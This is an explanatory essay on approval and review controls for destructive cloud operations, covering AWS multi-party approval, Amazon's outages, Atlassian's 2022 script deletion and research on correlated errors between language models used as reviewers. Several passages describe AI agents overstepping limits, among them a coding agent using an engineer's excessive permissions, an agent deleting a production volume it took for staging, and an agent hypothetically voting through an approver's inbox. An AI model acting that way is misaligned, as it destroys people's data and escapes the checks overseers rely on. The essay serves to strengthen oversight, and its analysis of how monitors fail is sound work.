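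The administrator who manages the company's logins could get round all this by resetting an approver's credentials and voting in his name. In February 2026 AWS began to require a one-time code, emailed to the approver's registered address (AWS, 2026). This helps, but companies increasingly let AI agents read their employees' email. An agent that could read an approver's inbox would need only his login to cast his vote.

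The procedure does less to help an approver detect a wrong act. The details that AWS lists for the approver include the requester, the operation, the time, the account, the Region (the group of data centres) and the requester's comments. These identify the requester more than they describe what would be lost. An approver who wants to know whether a live service depends on the data has to look it up, and if the requester is an agent, its comments may persuade the approver before that check. The first approver may also have reviewed the request 20 hours before the last vote triggers the operation.

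The protection covers only a predefined list of operations, so a customer can't attach it to every command that deletes something. In April 2026, AWS extended it to imports of root certificates, the files that determine which other certificates a payment system trusts (AWS, 2026). According to AWS, a customer who has lost access to its account can also ask its approval team to release backups from an isolated vault. This would help the customer recover from a wrong deletion, but wouldn't prevent one.

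### Why a larger team can be a weaker check

A company has to choose the size of its approval team and how many approvals an operation needs. In an AWS example, the operation runs as soon as three members of a team of five approve it, even if the other two haven't answered. Since silence counts as a refusal, two explicit refusals evidently don't stop it either. An approver who spots an error may therefore be unable to stop the operation, and a careful one may still be reading the request when the third approval arrives.

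Suppose a team has $N$ approvers, $M$ acceptances are enough, and each approver misses a wrong request with probability $m$. If everyone votes and they err independently, the chance that a wrong request passes is

$$P(\text{passes}) = \sum_{k=M}^{N} \binom{N}{k} m^k (1-m)^{N-k}.$$

With $m$ at one half, an invented but not unreasonable figure, the results are:

| Votes needed | Team size | Wrong requests that pass |
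|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 25% |
| 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 81% |
| 3 | 5 | 50% |
| 4 | 5 | 19% |

When a request needs two approvals, expanding the team from two people to five more than triples the share of wrong requests that pass. If an agent asks all five, its wrong request passes when any two of them miss the error. Companies still have a good reason to keep large teams, because approvers sleep and go on holiday.

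A simple remedy is to let any refusal stop the request until someone has investigated it. If two acceptances are still enough, a wrong request passes only if the first two voters both miss the error, which happens 25 per cent of the time on the same assumptions, whatever the size of the team. One stubborn or confused approver could block legitimate work, but blocking a deletion seldom does much harm.

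Some approvers also never answer requests. To find them, AWS recommends sending test requests every 90 days (*Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining*, 2026). Testing whether approvers would refuse a bad request would require planting errors in the requests.

### Two people in European law

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement, for example by comparing faces from a street camera with a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the text reproduced by Blue Note Logic, which sells compliance software.

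This wording covers most of the five conditions. Competence and training should help both people understand the task and spot errors, and authority should let them reject the match. The Act also specifies "natural persons", so a second AI model doesn't count. "Separately" is the most valuable word, because it should rule out one officer signing whatever the other has just signed. But both people will probably look at the same two photographs, and both know the system has already reported a match.

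The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong identification can do the most harm in these fields, so the exception could remove much of the rule's value. Some other systems fall outside the high-risk category. The European Commission gives the example of a camera at a stadium entrance that checks for banned visitors. It does not consider this identification remote, because people actively step in front of the camera.

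Article 14(5) does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December date applies to remote biometric identification, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 14(5) is a useful precedent for requiring two people to verify a machine's conclusion before anyone acts on it, although it does not require anyone to approve an agent's deletion of a database.

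### What Amazon changed after its outages

In December 2025 an outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 cloud Regions. The Financial Times linked it to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon employees told the newspaper that the company treats its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gives them the same permissions, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*. They also said that in this outage and an earlier one, the engineers had not needed the approval normally required from a second person.

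Amazon called the newspaper's account inaccurate. In a statement that TechTarget dates to 20 February 2026, the company blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also denied that a second event had affected AWS. Amazon added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

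The two accounts disagree about whether the AI was to blame, but they are compatible on how the outage happened. The engineer's role gave too much access, and the agent could use all of it. Amazon responded by introducing "mandatory peer review for production access", which suggests that nobody had been required to review this access before.

The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the review covers an agent's access. If a colleague approves only the engineer's access to the live system, the agent may then issue many commands that nobody else sees. Requiring the colleague to approve each change prevents the engineer and the agent from acting alone, but the colleague soon faces the same stream of prompts that wore down Anthropic's testers.

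A second dispute followed in March 2026, over Amazon's shopping website. The site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The Financial Times reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor and that someone had removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. It also reported that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*).

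Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, that none had involved AI-written code, and that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. But NDTV, citing documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers. In those documents, senior vice president Dave Treadwell promised temporary practices that would add "controlled friction" to important changes.

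Amazon denied having a special approval rule for engineers using AI, but it could still be giving extra scrutiny to every change to its most important systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it. That would also be the better policy, because a wrong change to the checkout page does the same damage either way, and engineers may not always be able to say how much of a change came from an AI tool.

In Amazon's account of the one AI-related incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer's agreement was a weak check on the tool because he apparently had no evidence of his own. A senior engineer's review would have helped if she had remembered that the wiki was out of date, but if she had checked the proposed change against the same wiki, she would probably have approved it too.

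### A reviewed script deletes 883 sites

In 2022, Atlassian, which makes project management software, deleted hundreds of its customers' sites with a script that engineers had reviewed and tested, according to the company's own account (Atlassian, 2022). No AI was involved.

The company wanted to remove an old app from customers' sites because it had built the app's functions into another product. One team requested the deletion and another ran it. The requesting team mistakenly supplied the identifiers of the sites instead of those of the apps. The deletion service accepted both kinds and deleted whatever the identifier referred to, whether an app or a whole site, with no prompt for the engineers to confirm which they meant.

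A colleague's review, a test and a trial run all failed to prevent the error:

| Check | What it covered | Why it missed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Which function of the deletion service the script called, and how | Nobody compared the identifiers with what they referred to |
| Test in staging | Whether the script ran properly | The identifiers did not exist in staging |
| First live run, on 30 sites | The script, with correct identifiers | The team had collected these identifiers before the miscommunication |

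The script contained the wrong identifiers, so the reviewers could have seen them. They were qualified to judge the code and could have stopped the script, but the standard review process did not include checking the identifiers. A site's identifier also probably looks much like an app's to somebody reading a long list.

The trial run was probably the most misleading of the checks. It used the live system and removed the app from 30 sites with no side effects, so the engineers had good reason to feel confident. But it tested the script without the new list. A trial on the first few entries of the list the team meant to use would have deleted only a handful of sites, and somebody could have noticed before the rest were deleted.

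Atlassian's script ran for 23 minutes on 5 April and deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers. The first customer complained after eight minutes. If the script deleted sites at a steady pace, about 300 had gone by then, and stopping it immediately would have saved roughly two-thirds of the total. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm, because the deletions had gone through a standard process, and the company did not connect the complaint with the script until an hour later.

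Atlassian had backups, and no customer lost more than five minutes of data. But it had only prepared to restore one site at a time, and some customers waited up to 14 days. According to iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*, the engineers had also run the script in the wrong mode. It permanently deleted the sites instead of marking them for deletion, which would have left them recoverable.

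A second reviewer with the same instructions would very likely have approved the script. An AI reviewer might have done better, since it could have looked up all 883 identifiers without losing concentration, but an ordinary program could have done this more reliably. If the deletion service had required the engineers to state "app" or "site" and compared their answer with its own record for each identifier, it would have rejected the first one.

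Atlassian's main remedy was to require that deletions across its systems be recoverable. By November 2022 it had also reduced the number of services that could delete anything and was preparing to delay site deletions (Atlassian, 2022).

### How often two models make the same error

An AI reviewer is useful only if it catches errors that the agent makes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures something close to this by comparing the wrong answers that many language models gave to the same exam questions. The data came from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. For every pair of models, the researchers examined the questions that both had got wrong.

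| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs gave the same wrong answer, on average | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs that agreed more often than chance | 97.5% | 100% |

Some of this agreement is unsurprising. Two models that Meta built on the same base chose the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99 per cent of their shared errors, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A company that buys its reviewer from a different supplier may therefore get less variety than it expects.

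Using a different supplier still helps somewhat. In the Hugging Face data, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they shared a basic architecture. For two models of average accuracy, switching to a pair that differs in both company and architecture would therefore lower agreement from roughly 54 to 40 per cent, still about three times the level expected by chance.

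Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after controlling for developer and architecture. Goel and colleagues reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that also accounts for how likely each model was to give each answer. Waiting for better models may therefore not solve the problem, because a better reviewer makes fewer errors, but those it makes are more likely to match the agent's.

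*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) supports the same conclusion on a narrower subject. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. The paper attributes this gap to shared errors, although a vote can also do worse than its best member because weaker models outnumber it.

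Such studies sometimes count answers as shared errors when the test is at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, from a test of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. In a few cases, nearly every model chose the same answer because the test was flawed. The published figures therefore somewhat overstate how often models fail together, but a few bad questions are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 42 versus 13 per cent.

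### What shared errors mean for a reviewer

These percentages are not the degree of dependence used in the reliability formulas. They describe only questions that both models got wrong, whereas a company needs to know how often the reviewer lets through an error that the agent has made. If the reviewer answers the question for itself and a program compares the two answers, then

$$P(\text{error passes} \mid \text{agent errs}) = r \times s,$$

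where $r$ is the chance that the reviewer is also wrong and $s$ is the chance that its wrong answer matches the agent's. Kim and colleagues' 60 and 42 per cent are estimates of $s$.

Suppose the reviewer is also wrong in half of the cases that the agent gets wrong. With $s$ at 60 per cent, 30 per cent of the agent's errors pass the comparison. If the company asks the reviewer only whether the deletion is safe, the only wrong answer in these cases is yes, so $s$ is 1 and half of the errors pass. It is therefore better to ask a model reviewer which volume the task calls for, and what the volume contains, than to ask it to approve the agent's choice.

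A reviewer can do well in tests and still share the agent's errors. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the planted commands, but these weren't mistakes a similar model had made while doing its job. If the classifier shared half of an agent's mistakes and missed 11 per cent of the rest, it would let through about 56 per cent of them all. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used models to grade other models. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. A company should therefore test its reviewer on cases with known answers, preferably including deletions that its own agents got wrong.

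The Colombian results also suggest that a provider would do better to hold a deletion for a person whenever its models disagree than to let them vote. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. The paper concludes that no way of combining the answers could recover this knowledge without outside information, because nobody can tell which model to believe. But a provider can see that the models disagree without knowing which is right. If all 15 had to agree, a wrong answer could have passed on at most 1.6 per cent of the questions, against 15.7 per cent with the vote. A panel that large would also block a lot of legitimate work, so two or three strong models are probably a better compromise.

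None of these studies tested models on reviewing infrastructure commands. In an exam, every model sees the same question and needs no further facts, so shared errors come from what the models have learned. Many wrong deletions happen simply because the agent lacked a fact or had one wrong. By its own account, the agent at PocketOS assumed that the volume belonged to staging. A reviewing model from another company would have had no better information if it read only the agent's request and explanation. Even a copy of the same model could have seen that the volume was in production if it had read-only access to the provider's records.

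For that kind of error, giving the reviewer different evidence is likely to help more than choosing a different model. Doing both is better still and takes little extra effort. The reviewer should receive the user's original request, look up the target independently, and have no credentials that allow it to delete anything.

The same reasoning applies to the choice of a second human. A second engineer would read the same log as the first and would not notice that the accounts department needs a volume once a quarter. Somebody from accounts may know nothing about storage volumes but can immediately say that the quarterly figures are on it. The engineer can therefore check that the command has the right target and leave the data's owner to confirm that the data is safe to lose.
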